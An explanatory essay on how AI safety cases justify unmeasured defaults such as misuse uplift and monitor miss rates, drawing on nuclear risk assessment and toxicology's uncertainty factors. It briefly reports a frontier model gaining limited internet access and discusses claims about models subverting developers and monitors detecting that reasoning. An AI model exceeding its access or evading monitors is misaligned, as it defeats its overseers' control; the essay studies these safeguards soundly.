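# Justifying default uplift and error-rate assumptions in AI safety cases

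## What a safety case is and where default numbers enter it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people, such as nuclear power and aviation. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Safety cases often contain numbers, such as how often a valve sticks, how likely an operator is to miss an alarm, or how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Engineers can measure some of these on the system itself. For others, they use a default value, a number set by custom or agreement rather than measured on that system. AI developers often need defaults because the events that worry them most are rare or have never happened, and each new model is a new system.

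### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim and splits it into sub-claims small enough to check. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives an AI version, in which the top claim is that a developer's AI systems, together with the software and people around them, will not cause a catastrophe. The developer breaks this into narrower claims, for example that the model's weights (its learned numbers) will not leave the server, or that the systems will not develop weapons of mass destruction. The developer also has to defend claims about the setting, such as that companies allowed to train the model further will follow the terms of service. It then examines each part of the system separately, followed by the ways the parts could do harm in combination.

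Each sub-claim needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. The argument is easy to leave out. Suppose the sub-claim is that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and the evidence is that it failed a set of questions on laboratory work. The failure supports the claim only if the questions are no harder than the real task, the testers elicited the model's best performance, and nobody finds a way to elicit better performance next year. The argument has to justify these conditions, and most of the unmeasured numbers in AI safety cases are assumptions about conditions like them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point to an AI framework that gives evidence for a claim of no risk of novel cyberattack but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

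Feakins and colleagues trace the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The automotive industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since adopted it. The regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that its own system meets it, so the argument has to fit that system. Safety engineers start writing the case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. They use the term "paper safety" for the failure in which people write a case to confirm a decision they have already made.

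The same three researchers complain that AI developers have mostly borrowed only the last step, testing before release. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the final tests are one part of the case. In much of the AI literature, the developer tests a finished model, finds nothing wrong and concludes that it can deploy the model. If that description is fair (the researchers allow that the AI work is new and its testing rigorous), the numbers matter more, because a case that rests mainly on tests of a finished model depends on how likely those tests are to find problems, and someone has to estimate that likelihood.

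### Where safety cases stand in AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. That year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made safety cases a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added them to their safety frameworks.

OpenAI took a firmer position on 28 September 2026, shortly after it had paused training of its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. Its post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the scores it earns shape its later behaviour.)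 Full safety cases remain "an aspirational north star" for the company, which acknowledges that the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability would make it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

The technical part of the guidelines covers training the model to act as intended, containing it in sealed environments, and monitoring what it does. The organisational part is stricter. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that a colleague must write a dissent report on each finished case, looking for flaws and independently assessing the risk, and that the training team must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the contents. If someone later finds a flaw that could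 invalidate the case, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect immediately.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that all this applies only to reinforcement learning and leaves out deployment, both internal and public. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that full adoption would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

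OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October after tightening its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By 18 November the company was describing safety cases as something it already had. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among its "new processes" and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. Outsiders cannot judge from that phrase alone how complete the safety cases are.

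The outside assessors that OpenAI signed up that month to complement its safety cases give a better view of what a case might contain. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These have the form of sub-claims, and supporting the last one eventually requires an estimate of how often a monitor would notice such reasoning.

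Governments have so far asked for less. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to mandate requirements, and Tam, in *United States*, describes a largely voluntary federal approach alongside state laws such as California's, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists pre-release safety evidence and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation. Company leaders have gone further. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed at the end of November that the law require a risk assessment before each training run and before internal use. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders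 proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, though InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

### A worked example

Clymer and colleagues treat probabilities as an optional part of a safety case. A developer may assign a probability to each claim, combine these into an overall risk, and compare that risk with a threshold, such as their example of 0.1%. A developer that does this needs a probability for every claim, including those it has no data on.

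The following example is invented, and its figures describe no real model. A developer wants to know the chance that, in a given year, some group carries out a particular attack with the model's help. It multiplies three numbers:

yearly risk = baseline × uplift × share of attempts that safeguards miss

The baseline is the success rate, speed or risk without the AI system, here a 0.1% chance per year. Uplift is how far access to the system raises a person's or group's success or speed, usually as a multiple of the baseline. The developer puts it at 3. The detection rate is the probability that a test or monitor flags a problem when the problem is present. If the safeguards catch 80% of attempts, they miss 20%, so the yearly risk is 0.1% × 3 × 0.2 = 0.06%, which is below a threshold of 0.1%.

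A second analyst finds the same evidence thin and assumes an uplift of 10 and a missed share of 0.5, which gives a risk of 0.1% × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5%.

| Input (invented) | First analyst | Second analyst | What the developer could measure | What it would usually assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1% | 0.1% | Very little, with few or no past attacks to count | The value itself |
| Uplift | 3 | 10 | How people do on stand-in tasks with and without the model | That the multiple holds for a real attack |
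| Missed share | 0.2 | 0.5 | How many staged attempts get past the safeguards | That real attackers do no better |
| Yearly risk | 0.06% | 0.5% | | |

The second result is more than eight times the first and falls on the other side of the threshold. Changing only the uplift to 10 gives 0.2%, and changing only the missed share to 0.5 gives 0.15%, so either change is enough to cross the threshold. With the other two inputs at the first analyst's values, the decision depends on whether uplift is above or below 5, and neither analyst has run a test that could show which it is.

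Multiplying average uplift by the average evasion rate assumes that the two are unrelated. A skilled group might both gain more from the model and evade the safeguards more often, and the product would then understate the risk. The calculation also leaves out people whom the safeguards stop but who then go ahead without the model's help.

### Getting the most out of a model

Several of the remaining terms concern what a test can show about a model's abilities. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through better prompts, tools, added software or further training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that developers' policies include tests intended to elicit a model's full capabilities. To argue that a model is unable to cause harm, Clymer and colleagues must assume both that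 a model which fails the stand-in tasks would also fail the real ones, and that fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. They concede that testers are unlikely to find the best supporting software for any given task, so they must argue that testers come close enough to what a bad actor would find.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model can do and what it could do with better elicitation. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that no team inside a laboratory will draw out as much as the whole internet does after release, so developers should set their thresholds with room to spare. This room is called a safety margin. For example, a developer that believes a model scoring 60 on some test would be dangerous might act at 40. But the right margin depends on the size of the elicitation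 gap, which the test did not measure, so the 20 points are likely to come from convention or a guess.

Developers often defend a default assumption as conservative, meaning that any error in it overstates the risk. Clymer and colleagues use the word this way when they have the developer assume that some models and users will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. Calling a number conservative is a factual claim about how it compares with the true value. An uplift of 10 is conservative if the true figure is 7 but understates the risk if it is 30, and a developer who does not know the true figure cannot show that 10 is conservative just because it feels high. Cautious estimates are high for uplift but low for detection rates. When inputs are multiplied together, a cautious value for one does not ensure a cautious result, because another may be too optimistic.

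### Two kinds of doubt

A measured number can be wrong because of random scatter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that testers stage 500 attempts to get past the safeguards and 100 succeed. The missed share is 0.2, with a usual 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.24. With 5,000 attempts and the same proportion of successes, the interval narrows to roughly 0.19 to 0.21. More testing reduces this uncertainty by an amount statisticians can calculate.

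The testers may also have measured the wrong thing. If every staged attempt was a single message, while real attackers spread a request over a long conversation, the true missed share could be 0.5, and 5,000 attempts would only make the developer more confident in a figure that doesn't apply to real attacks. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic raised a similar worry, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real situations. No formula gives the right interval for this kind of uncertainty, so somebody has to judge how far the test is from real use and widen the range accordingly. Nuclear analysts do much the same when they borrow a failure rate from other equipment and attach an error factor (the 95th percentile of an uncertain quantity divided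 by its median).

Developers report scatter more readily than the other doubt, I suspect because software computes it. Scatter hardly matters in the invented example, because the yearly risk stays under the threshold across the whole interval from 0.16 to 0.24, though not if the value jumps to 0.5.

### What makes a number a default

Whether a number is an estimate or a default depends on where it came from, not on its size or accuracy. An uplift of 3 is an estimate if the developer measured it by comparing people who had the model with people who didn't. It is a default if it came from an earlier report, a convention in the field or a round figure agreed on in a meeting. One way to tell them apart is to imagine replacing the model with a stronger one. An estimate would have to be changed, or at least measured again, while a default would stay the same. Many real inputs combine the two, such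 as a measured value for a stand-in task multiplied by a customary factor to estimate the value for the real task. Readers may have trouble separating the two parts because, as Martino Lena (2026) observes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, nothing compels developers to disclose such choices as decisions.

A default can still be a good number. Judging whether it is requires knowing where it came from, whether anyone has tested it, what the test found and how people use it now. The older defaults are nuclear engineers' error factors and toxicologists' tenfold factors. The AI defaults are the multiples of computing power used as a margin between tests, the amount of capability that a test misses, the uplift for biological weapons, the speed-up of AI research, experts' inputs to models of misuse, and the chance that a test catches a dangerous model.

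## Error factors in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers had to estimate probabilities nobody had measured long before AI developers did. In the early 1970s the US government wanted to know how likely a serious reactor accident was, but there had been too few accidents to calculate a rate. A group under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, split possible accidents into sequences of equipment failures and operator mistakes, gave each failure or mistake a probability, and combined the probabilities. Engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment. Stephen Hanauer, a government reactor-safety specialist, was persuaded but uneasy. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The group's report came out in 1975, and engineers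 still call it by its number, WASH-1400.

Because good failure data were scarce, the *Reactor Safety Study* accepted risk estimates accurate to about a factor of ten, which allowed it to use failure rates with large spreads. Its data appendices treated each rate as a probability distribution and warned that the same data might be too rough for general reliability work.

### What an error factor states

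Suppose an engineer's best guess is that a valve fails to open once in 1,000 attempts, and that she is 90% sure the true rate lies between a third of that and three times that. Her error factor is 3. The definition assumes that the logarithm of the rate follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. In a normal distribution, 95% of the probability lies below a point 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so

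error factor = 95th percentile ÷ median = exp(1.645σ)

An error factor of 3 corresponds to a σ of about 0.67, and one of 10 to a σ of 1.40. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the 95th percentile is the median multiplied by the error factor and the 5th is the median divided by it. The range between these percentiles is therefore ninefold for an error factor of 3 and a hundredfold for an error factor of 10.

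The mean of a lognormal quantity is higher than its median by a factor of exp(σ²/2). With an error factor of 3, the mean is 25% higher than the median, and with an error factor of 10, it is 2.7 times the median. Widening the range therefore raises the mean risk even if the median stays the same, and an analyst who reports only medians will miss the increase.

### The handbook's table

Operator mistakes were harder to put numbers on than valves. Two specialists at Sandia Laboratories, Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, expanded the human-error part of WASH-1400 into a large reference work, first as a draft for comment. It gives estimated human error probabilities, meaning the chance that a person gets a given task wrong on one occasion. For analysts who need a range around such an estimate, it has a general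 rule that depends on the size of the estimate:

| Estimated error probability | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | divide by 10 | multiply by 10 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | divide by 3 | multiply by 3 |
| Above 0.01 | divide by 5 | multiply by 2 to 5 |

The rule can be reduced to one error factor per row, 10, 3 and 5, although the 5 is only approximate because the upper bound in the last row is often closer to the estimate than the lower bound is. At the boundary between the first two rows, a higher estimate can get a lower upper bound. An estimate of 0.0009 gets an upper bound of 0.009, while an estimate of 0.001 gets one of 0.003.

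The bounds trace back to studies of factory work. The psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst workers in various jobs, after discarding the top and bottom 0.1%. In production work, the ratio of best to worst output was usually nearer 2 to 1 than 3 to 1. It was 1.73 for people mounting filaments in light bulbs and 2.57 for experienced hosiery loopers. Wechsler warned that ratios of errors could mislead. In 1962, L. W. Rook of Sandia examined six months of defect records from a large electronics plant and found a ratio of about 2 to 1 for defects as well.

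Swain and Guttmann then assumed that the 95th percentile of error probability among nuclear plant staff was four times the 5th, which is an error factor of 2. They called the resulting curve "merely suggestive" until somebody collected data on plant staff. They then widened the bounds to error factors of 3, 5 or 10 by judgement, without a calculation, to allow for less routine tasks, differences between plants and doubt about the central estimates. They chose limits "that we feel confident include the true HEPs" (human error probabilities). They meant these limits as 5th and 95th percentiles but admitted that it was difficult to attach an exact probability to them. The only measured part of the rule is the variation among factory workers, and most of the width comes from the judgement of two experienced people.

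Some of the central values have a similar history. In 1975, WASH-1400 put the chance that a checker misses a colleague's mistake at 10%. Swain and Guttmann kept this figure as their general approximation in 1980 because they had "found no data to warrant modification" of it. In the industrial studies they drew on, inspectors caught between 30% and 90% of defects, so a 10% miss rate is at the optimistic end. Their reason for choosing that end was that checks in nuclear plants are less passive than on an assembly line and the checker usually knows what to look for. But they kept the figure because they lacked data to change it, so its reuse is not evidence that it was right. They also reported finding no objective data for moderately high stress, and multiplied error probabilities by 2 for step-by-step tasks and by 5 for tasks where the operator has to respond to changing readings.

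### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Risk models multiply many such inputs together, and the doubt accumulates. If the inputs are independent, meaning that an error in one tells the analyst nothing about the error in another, the squares of the logarithms add:

(ln EF)² = (ln EF₁)² + (ln EF₂)² + (ln EF₃)²

where EF is the error factor of the product. Three inputs with an error factor of 3 give exp(√3 × ln 3), or about 6.7. This is well below 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 because the three are unlikely to be near the top of their ranges together. If they are fully correlated, so that one is at its 95th percentile whenever the others are, the error factor is the full 27.

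The first analyst in the invented AI example estimated a yearly risk of 0.06%, against a threshold of 0.1%. The results below are for the case where each of the three inputs has an error factor of 3 and its stated value is the median.

| Correlation between each pair of inputs | Error factor of the product | 95th percentile of yearly risk | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6.7 | 0.4% | 0.12% |
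| 0.5 | 15 | 0.9% | 0.23% |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 27 | 1.6% | 0.45% |

In every row, the median is 0.06%, which passes, but the average fails. In the independent row, there is about a one-in-three chance that the true risk is above the threshold. A developer could therefore pass or fail with the same inputs, depending on whether the rule uses the median or the average.

An analyst who multiplies inputs has to assume some level of correlation between them. Zero is the easiest assumption because it needs no further evidence, but it is still a claim about the inputs, and often a doubtful one, because estimates in a plant model tend to come from the same handbook or the same few specialists. If Swain and Guttmann were too optimistic about tired operators, every human error probability in the model that rests on their judgement is too low. Measuring the correlation would require a long record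 of how far past estimates missed and whether they missed in the same direction, and such records hardly exist for rare events. Independence is therefore also a default value, and it is not conservative when the inputs share a source.

The effect can be large even in a simple system. Suppose two identical valves fail independently of each other, at a rate the engineer knows only to within an error factor of 10. Both valves share this rate, so if it is higher than she thinks, it is higher for both. The average chance that both fail is therefore about seven times what she gets by squaring the average rate for one valve.

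The shape of the distribution seems to matter much less. Swain and Guttmann report that when the statistician W. E. Vesely tried different distributions for the human failure estimates during the work on WASH-1400, the predicted availability of the safety systems hardly changed. They concluded that a normal or lognormal distribution would usually give the same answer, though one with a very different shape might not.

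### Were the ranges wide enough?

The first serious check came from an outside committee that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear safety regulator, set up in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The committee published its findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). According to the NRC's summary, the committee could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". Lewis said the same on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and added that he thought Rasmussen agreed. The committee praised the method. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), its harshest criticism was of some "indefensible" calculations and a reassuring executive summary that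 ignored the uncertainty.

The power industry's reviewers disputed only part of this. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, by the contractor Science Applications, estimated that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. It also found that the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was too small by a factor of 13. Another industry-side analysis, based on operating experience with commercial and naval reactors, conceded that the bounds might be too narrow and objected mainly to the word "greatly".

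People who disagreed about the central estimate mostly agreed about the spread. If Science Applications was right, WASH-1400 overstated the risk and understated the uncertainty in its estimate. Making the central estimate more conservative does not correct the range. By 1985, doubt had extended to the experts who supplied the ranges, as in Apostolakis's (1985) *The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis: How Good Are the Experts?*

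Human error estimates can be tested directly by putting real operators in a simulated accident and counting what goes wrong. Researchers did this at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, where plant crews began running accident scenarios in a control-room simulator in late 2006. Teams of analysts predicted the crews' performance without knowing the results, and the NRC's final report on the study compares their predictions with the outcomes. Earlier exercises had mostly compared methods with each other, so two methods could agree and both be wrong. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* identifies the comparison with data as the study's main novelty.

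After the pilot phase, the international study covered nine operator actions during a steam generator tube rupture (a leak from the reactor's cooling water into the steam side of the plant) and four during a loss of feedwater. The researchers compared both the analysts' numbers and their reasoning with what happened, since an analyst may predict the right failure rate for the wrong reason. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a US follow-up meant to confirm and expand the findings. The journal series on both studies, *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019), includes comparisons between analysts using the same method. These comparisons matter because two trained people using the same table of default values should at least reach similar numbers.

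However well designed, simulator studies have too few attempts to check very small failure rates. If 15 crews attempt a task and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence). Checking a claimed rate of 0.001 would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Simulator runs can show whether analysts know which tasks are hard and why crews fail at them, and can reveal when an estimate for a hard task is far too low. They provide almost no evidence about the first row of the handbook's table, where the probabilities are smallest and the error factor is 10.

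Requalification examinations give analysts more operator attempts to count. When failure rates estimated with ASEP, a simplified version of the handbook's method, were compared with operators' examination results, the two differed by a factor of two on average. The estimates had little or no bias for tasks with low estimated failure rates, but considerable bias for tasks with higher ones. A factor of two is within an error factor of 3, so the central estimates were fairly good. This doesn't show that nine in ten true values fall within their stated ranges, as the error factors imply. Examination results are also a poor substitute for data from real emergencies.

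### The case for a rough shared number

Defenders of these defaults make more modest claims for them than critics sometimes assume. Swain and Guttmann thought their probabilities were adequate for comparing equipment and procedures within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". If every analyst uses the same table, a difference between two plants' results is more likely to come from the plants than from the analysts. The final edition, *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), is intended both for estimation and for helping readers recognise equipment and policies that make mistakes more likely, so that these can be improved.

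A rough model can also show which inputs affect the result enough to be worth measuring and which can remain guesses. Parkinson, Rasmussen and Hinkle (1979), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Reactor Safety Study*, varied the failure probabilities in WASH-1400 to find out which contributed most to the risk from each of the two main types of US reactor.

The best evidence for this view is the 1979 accident that destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. After the Lewis report, the Commission had told its staff to be careful with probabilistic methods, and by the NRC's account the field was dead for two months. WASH-1400's numbers were unreliable, but it had already drawn attention to small coolant leaks and operator error, and the accident involved both. This is only one accident, and the study's other warnings may have been less relevant, but it was enough to revive the method.

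The defence works as long as the error affects both sides of a comparison equally. Suppose, with invented figures, that one design relies on an operator who fails 0.003 of the time and another on an automatic valve that fails 0.002 of the time, so the valve looks better. If the operator's true failure rate is 0.001, the bottom of its range, the operator is better. The error in the default for human error doesn't cancel out, because only one design relies on an operator. When a design is judged against a fixed threshold, there is no second design to cancel the error, so it directly affects the decision.

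Current practice relies more on data. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory use operating records to update industry-average failure rates for plant components. Analysts can start from these rates and revise them with a plant's own data. *Appendix B Generic Failure Data* repeats the researchers' caution that analysts who do this should check that the plant's data are consistent with the average. With this check, a plant can correct the default. For human error, the NRC now has a method called IDHEAS-ECA, which calculates the error probability from the ways a person's thinking can fail and the conditions that influence it. The method comes with a compilation of human error data. Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, asks whether data could replace the methods altogether. The calculation involving 3,000 attempts suggests that data could not replace them for very rare errors.

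### Failures with a common cause

Nuclear engineers have a second well-known default, for the case where it is the failures themselves that are linked. Suppose a plant has two pumps and needs only one. If each fails 1% of the time, independently, both fail 0.01% of the time. But a flood or a careless repair can disable both at once. Engineers often represent this with a beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures whose cause also takes out its twin. If q is the chance that one pump fails, the chance that both fail is approximately

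βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1% and β at 10%, this is 0.1% + 0.008%, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the figure for independent pumps. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. A third pump would cut the independent figure a hundredfold, but would lower the estimate that includes β only from 0.108% to 0.100%. The choice of β therefore largely determines how safe a system with backup components appears.

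A β of 10% is a common default. According to the engineering blog *Typical Common Cause?*, NASA's guide to probabilistic risk assessment suggests it where no other data are available. The blog is more critical of having designers estimate β for a specific plant, because a company with poor safety practices is likely to overrate its maintenance, arrive at a low β and so allow itself a less robust design. A fixed 10% at least prevents the company from setting β lower.

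WASH-1400 had its own procedure for common-cause failures, but Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation thought the basis for its numbers extremely weak. Analysts have since built databases of these failures, from which they can estimate β, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. They also apply this estimate to equipment that has no such records, assuming that the share is the same there. If it isn't, the result is off by nearly the same factor. For two redundant pumps, a true β of 20% instead of 10% nearly doubles the chance of losing both.

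## Tenfold uncertainty factors in chemical safety

Toxicologists use a simpler default than the nuclear engineers' error factors, and an older one. To decide how much of a food additive or pesticide people can safely eat every day for life, they feed it to groups of animals at several doses. They find the highest dose at which they observe no harm and divide it by 100:

acceptable daily intake = highest dose with no observed harm ÷ 100

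Suppose rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100 gives an acceptable daily intake for people of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult. Toxicologists call the 100 a safety factor or an uncertainty factor. They generally don't use it for chemicals that cause cancer, because they don't assume that such chemicals have a harmless dose.

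A dose can cause harm that an animal study fails to detect. If none of 20 animals shows an effect, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, note that effects as large as 25% sometimes occur at the supposedly harmless dose. Studies with few animals tend to overestimate this dose, which raises the permitted dose for people. Part of the hundredfold gap between the two doses may therefore compensate for weak experiments, leaving less to cover differences between rats and people.

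### From one hundred to ten times ten

Lehman and Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed the factor in 1954. *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors* (Dourson and Stara, 1983) lists their reasons. People may be more sensitive than animals, and they differ from one another. Some are ill, while laboratory animals are healthy. Chemicals in food may also reinforce each other's effects. The only figures the paper reports from the proposal are that humans were 4 or 10 times as sensitive to arsenic or fluorine in the diet as dogs or rats. Toxicologists now apply the factor to doses per kilogram of body weight, but those figures did not compare doses that way.

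An expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies adopted the factor in 1957. According to Martin and colleagues, the committee called it arbitrary but thought it adequate "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary".

Over the next 25 years toxicologists came to treat the 100 as two factors of ten, one for differences between species and one for differences between people. The allowance for mixtures disappeared. In 1981 a UN meeting on pesticide residues decided that interactions between pesticides did not require a change in method, because the possible combinations were unlimited and there was very little data on them. The factor stayed at 100 even though it now covered less, which suggests that nobody had calculated it from the original reasons.

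In the early 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each tenfold factor further, into two parts. The first covers toxicokinetics, or how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a chemical. The second covers toxicodynamics, or how strongly the body reacts to a given amount of the chemical in the blood. He set the first part at 4 and the second at 2.5, which multiply to 10. The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme adopted the scheme in 1994 but split the factor for differences between people evenly, into two factors of 3.16.

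Renwick had limited data for these values. For differences between people, he looked at how seven compounds (six drugs and an artificial sweetener) passed through healthy adults. For five of the seven, the standard deviation was at most 80% of the mean. On a bell curve with that spread, the 99th percentile is 2.9 times the mean, and he rounded up to 4 because the studies were small. For differences between species, he admitted that his data would support a factor of 10 for toxicokinetics alone. He nevertheless made the parts fit the existing total of 100 so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

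### How much the factors cover

Dourson and Stara, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), made an early attempt to check the tens against data. For differences between individuals they used 490 tests of lethal doses in rats. Each test has a slope, the number of standard deviations by which the response shifts when the dose rises tenfold. To get from the dose that kills half the rats to one that kills only the most sensitive 0.13%, three standard deviations lower, one has to divide the dose by

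10^(3 ÷ slope)

With a slope of 3, the divisor is exactly 10. About 92% of the slopes were steeper, so a factor of 10 was enough for those chemicals. At the average slope of 7.8, a factor of 2.4 would be enough. But laboratory rats are much more alike than people. Dourson and Stara also cited a sixfold range of sensitivity among children and a three- to fivefold difference between children and adults, and multiplied them to get an 18- to 30-fold range for humans.

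Dourson and Stara's evidence for the other tenfold factor, which covers differences between animals and humans, was mixed. If species are equally sensitive per unit of body surface, the equivalent human dose per kilogram is about six times lower than a rat's and more than ten times lower than a mouse's. Direct comparisons for metal poisons gave ratios of rat dose to human dose between 2.5 and 152, with a geometric mean of 12, so a factor of 10 would be too small for roughly half of a set like that. But in six comparisons of long-term pesticide doses, no ratio was above 9.4. Dourson and Stara concluded that the data supported both tenfold factors, but asked for more research on each.

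Martin and colleagues collected the later tests. The results below come from their review, except for the rat slopes.

| Data | Factor tested | What it failed to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal doses in rats, 490 tests | 10, between individuals | 8% of chemicals |
| Cancer drugs, mice against patients | 10, between species | 37% of drugs |
| Cancer drugs, rats against patients | 10, between species | 19% of drugs |
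| Cancer drugs, dogs against patients | 10, between species | 3% of drugs |
| How people process 60 compounds | 3.16 | 9,000 people per million |
| How strongly people react to 49 compounds | 3.16 | 19,000 people per million |
| Both kinds of human difference together | 10 | 162 people per million |
| Both species and human differences, from rat data | 100 | about 15% of chemicals |

The cancer-drug rows are the only large set with human toxicity data, but they represent food chemicals poorly. The researchers compared a dose that kills a tenth of the animals with the highest dose patients could tolerate. The drugs were given by injection for short periods, and the patients were already very ill. Martin and colleagues think nobody can tell whether the choice of chemicals in such databases makes the risk look larger or smaller than it is.

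Whether 162 people per million is acceptable depends on the target, and no law sets one for these chemicals. Martin and colleagues use a proposed target under which, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 person in 100,000 would suffer even a minimal effect. The tenfold factor fails to cover about 16 in 100,000, an estimate largely for healthy adults. Those people won't necessarily be harmed, because the separate factor for differences between species may be larger than necessary for a given chemical. Another group estimated how many people would respond at a tenth of the dose that affects 5% of people. Their estimate was about 8 in 100,000 for a typical chemical, but 2 in 1,000 when they set out to include 95% of chemicals.

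These analyses treat a default as a point on a distribution across chemicals, so choosing the factor means choosing what share of chemicals it should cover. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, points out that nobody knows this distribution exactly, and that allowing for the doubt makes it wider. Covering the same share of chemicals then takes a larger factor. The share covered also depends on the choice of data. Across the analyses that Martin and colleagues compared, a factor of 100 was too small for anywhere from under 5% to nearly 40% of chemicals.

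### Too strict or too lax

The US government's regulatory programme argued in 1990 that cautious assumptions could overstate risk by several orders of magnitude. In the passage printed by the Cato Institute, it called the resulting safety margins arbitrary and objected that scientists were hiding a value judgement in a calculation. It also argued that overstating risks diverted money to trivial ones.

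The complaint is strongest where toxicologists multiply several factors together. When they have only a short animal study, they have often divided by a further ten, for a total of 1,000. Dourson and Stara found that in 96% of comparisons, the harmless dose in a short study was less than ten times that in a long one. But the average ratio was only about 2, so using 10 made the permitted dose about five times lower than using the average would. European practice has moved towards the critics. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) recommends a factor of 2 for going from a 90-day study to a lifetime, based on several large comparisons. One, covering 2,200 rat studies, found that the harmless dose changed little with longer exposure.

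Critics on the other side say the factors miss sensitive people. The allowance for differences in how people process a chemical is 3.16. Some people have a variant of the liver enzyme CYP2D6 that breaks chemicals down slowly, and protecting 99% of them would take a factor of up to 52 for chemicals that depend on that enzyme. The difference in blood levels is often smaller, because the body may have other ways of clearing the chemical. Newborns are also at risk. In a study of 44 drugs, the drug stayed in the body more than 3.2 times as long as in the average adult for 70% of premature babies in their first week, about a quarter of full-term babies up to two months old, and no older children.

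The factor of 100 is harder to defend for mixtures. Martin and colleagues reject the common view that it is cautious enough to protect against combinations of chemicals as well. Even in the favourable case, where 100 chemicals act independently and each harms 0.01% of people, together they harm about 1%. In mammals, the evidence suggests that doses tend to add up even when chemicals work in different ways, so several chemicals could do harm together at doses that would each be harmless alone.

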